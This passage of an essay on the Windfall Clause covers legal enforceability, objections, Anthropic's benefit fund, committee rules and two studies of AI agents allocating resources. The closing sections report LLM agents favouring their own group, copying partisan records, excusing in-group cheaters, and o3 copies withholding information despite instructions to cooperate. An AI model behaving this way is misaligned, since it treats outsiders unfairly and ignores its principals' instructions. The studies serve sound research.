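The legal argument relies on the promise being cheap when the directors make it, because American courts judge directors by what they could know at the time. The promise may also earn the company goodwill from its employees, customers and governments. In a shorter version of the proposal, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) compare the promise with the large block of stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looks absurd in hindsight but was reasonable at the time.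 The company was then worth about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from the options.

The 2019 version also estimates the cost for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. This argument weakens as a company gets closer to earning that much. A board that waited until its AI was nearly ready would be giving away money its shareholders could already count on, and would need another legal basis, such as the public purpose of a public benefit corporation.

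### Objections to the Clause

Many people would rather have governments tax these profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, but they note that a clause needs the consent of only a few companies, not a political majority, and that it could send money abroad. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026, under which AI companies would pay a 50% levy to the US government in shares. OpenAI's leaders suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its equity into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays dividends to the state's residents, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа*. Either plan would involve more money than most companies have promised, but it could leave out people in other countries.

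The Clause could also discourage investment. A project that earned 20% before tax would leave its owners with 7.5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation, so a company might drop risky projects that were worth doing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such profits are very unlikely and that, if they did occur, sharing them would matter more than encouraging further innovation.

Investors might also prefer a rival that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying outsiders in shares, which would let the company raise money by selling new shares with first claim on its profits. This would help the company compete, but outsiders would be paid only after the new investors.

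Companies could try to evade the Clause by moving profits into a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the whole corporate group's profits together. They argue that selling the AI to a company outside the Clause wouldn't help either, because the sale price would count as profit.

A law student's post, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, is less optimistic about English courts. If a company broke its promise early, a judge might regard a future windfall as "remote speculation" and award little or nothing. The company could also sell its technology before it became valuable, and courts generally won't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. If a company owed $488 billion and had a 30% chance of having to pay after refusing, refusing would cost it about $146 billion on average, plus legal fees. The post recommends promising a special class of shares, because courts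 are more willing to order someone to hand over a unique thing than to enforce a promise of money. Its author found no foolproof solution and shelved the project in 2023.

### Later promises

Anthropic announced something similar a month before its listing. The company would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, and the board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). At the listing price, 5% would be worth about $55 billion.

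The fund's share could depend heavily on how each step is measured. If each step is a 50% rise on the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would bring the fund to 15% of the shares. If each step is half of the original baseline, the same increase would bring it to 41%. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline or how it would govern the fund.

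The fund also differs from the Windfall Clause, under which a separate body would receive the money and could sue for it. Anthropic's fund is a company it wholly owns, and the board may decline to add shares. Boston 25 News noted in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the AI companies hadn't settled who would choose the beneficiaries.

O'Keefe and colleagues want outsiders to have some say in that choice. They suggest letting the public elect some of the people who distribute the money, or letting individuals challenge in court how it is distributed. One possible recipient is the Windfall Trust, a proposed fund in which everyone on earth would have a share. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, payments would start with the most economically vulnerable people, and the institute was turning the project into a separate non-profit in late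 2024.

International promises to share have a mixed record. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the example of countries that provide genetic material for research abroad but usually don't get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products, despite several agreements. A closer example is OpenAI, which abandoned profit caps that worked much like a windfall clause.

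### Who could enforce a rule once control is secure?

Courts can enforce these rules while the controller is an ordinary company, because the state can seize its property or arrest its directors. But a controller that outsiders can't threaten could ignore a court ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the Clause probably can't, by itself, stop a company that deliberately breaks its legal commitments.

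The payments outsiders received before control became secure would be the safest, which is a reason to start paying early, even in small amounts. The Clause's 1% band would do this, and O'Keefe and colleagues add that early payments would make it harder for a company to claim later that it had never meant to be bound. A secure controller could still confiscate what it had given, but that takes more effort than not paying.

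After that, only the members could enforce the rules, and they would have most reason to defend the ones that protect themselves:

| Rule | Who on the committee would lose if the others dropped it? |
|---|---|
| Published votes | Generous members who want credit for their votes |
| Leader who answers to outsiders | Members who rely on outsiders to help restrain the leader |
| Seats for outsiders | The delegates |
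| Separate shares | Any member whose share the others could take |
| Promised share for outsiders | Only members who care about outsiders |

Separate shares are the most stable of these rules. Suppose nine members each own a ninth of 100 units, and any majority can seize the others' shares. Five members could seize the shares of the other four and hold 20 units each. Three of the five could then do the same to the other two, and two of those three to the third. The last two would have 50 units each and the other seven nothing. If everyone is equally likely to end up on the winning side, each member still gets about 11 units on average, but has a 78% chance of losing everything. Cautious members should therefore resist the first seizure even if they don't like the victims. This would benefit outsiders, because generous members would keep their shares and could give from them.

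A promise to outsiders has no such selfish defenders, but a veto could protect it. If the committee can cancel the promise only by unanimous vote, and each member is generous with probability 0.3, the promise survives 96% of the time. But every new committee gets another chance to cancel it. After ten complete changes of membership, the promise would have about a 66% chance of still standing, and less if members chose successors less generous than themselves.

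A veto also has to control something physical. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people must approve each payment. A committee could similarly build its AI to carry out major orders only when several members approved. But this would fail if one member could secretly change the software, or if enough members agreed to replace it.

### What if AI agents decide who gets what?

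A committee might leave the allocation to AI agents, either to save work or because it wanted a promise to outlast its current members. An agent with fixed instructions could keep paying outsiders after the members had lost interest, but whether it would treat them fairly is a separate question. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested a small version of that question on 15 OpenAI and three Claude large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

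Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agents received a record of who had given what to whom and then made further choices on their own. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus those it gave to the other.

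In some tests, agents had to give all their points away, so giving to others did not reduce what they kept. In others, they could keep points for themselves. In the 12 models that responded strongly to the group's name, the name alone produced a median favouritism of about 6 points when agents had to give everything away, and about 2 when they could keep points. The record of earlier rounds mattered more when agents could keep points, adding about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

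Chen then replaced the real record with invented ones. In one, each group had favoured its own members, and in another, the agent's own group had favoured the other side. The table shows favouritism for five of the models:

| Model | Name only, giving is free | Name only, giving is costly | Added by the real record, giving is costly | After reading that each group favoured itself | After reading that its own group favoured the other |
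|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in live play, where it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but the even record it was reading was its own. Given an invented partisan record, it favoured its own side by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, copying generosity to the other group but mostly not favouritism towards its own.

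If agents for a real controller behaved like this, their treatment of outsiders would depend heavily on the records they read. Agents that learned from the files of a board that had always put its own members first might do the same, while early records of generosity could help outsiders. With no record, most of the OpenAI models gave more to the poorer of two strangers, but for most of them the recipient's wealth stopped mattering once there was a record.

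The agents might also do little to check wrongdoing. When a member of their own group cheated and the rest of the group excused it, three of the OpenAI models became much less willing to give up a point to disown the cheater.

The points in Chen's game had no value outside it, and each result comes from only four to eight societies of agents. Rewording the instructions removed the effect of the record in some smaller models, so the evidence is strongest for the nine stronger OpenAI models. Both sides in the game were groups of AI agents, whereas a controller's agents would be dividing wealth between their owners and other humans, and their owners could tell them to be fair.

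Instructions don't always work, though. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran ten copies of the same model, gave each one information that the others needed, and told them all to maximise the group's total earnings. Sharing cost nothing. Copies of OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while copies of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. When the researchers made sharing automatic, o3 reached 95%, so its copies could do the task but often didn't pass on what the others had asked for. A small bonus for sharing helped models with this problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

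Neither study compared one agent with a group of agents that discussed a gift and agreed on it, which would be the AI counterpart of the Innsbruck experiment. A vote among copies of one model would probably add little protection, because the copies would tend to think alike. Using different models might not help if they all read the same files. After reading the record in which each group favoured itself, 16 of Chen's 18 models favoured their own side by more than five points.
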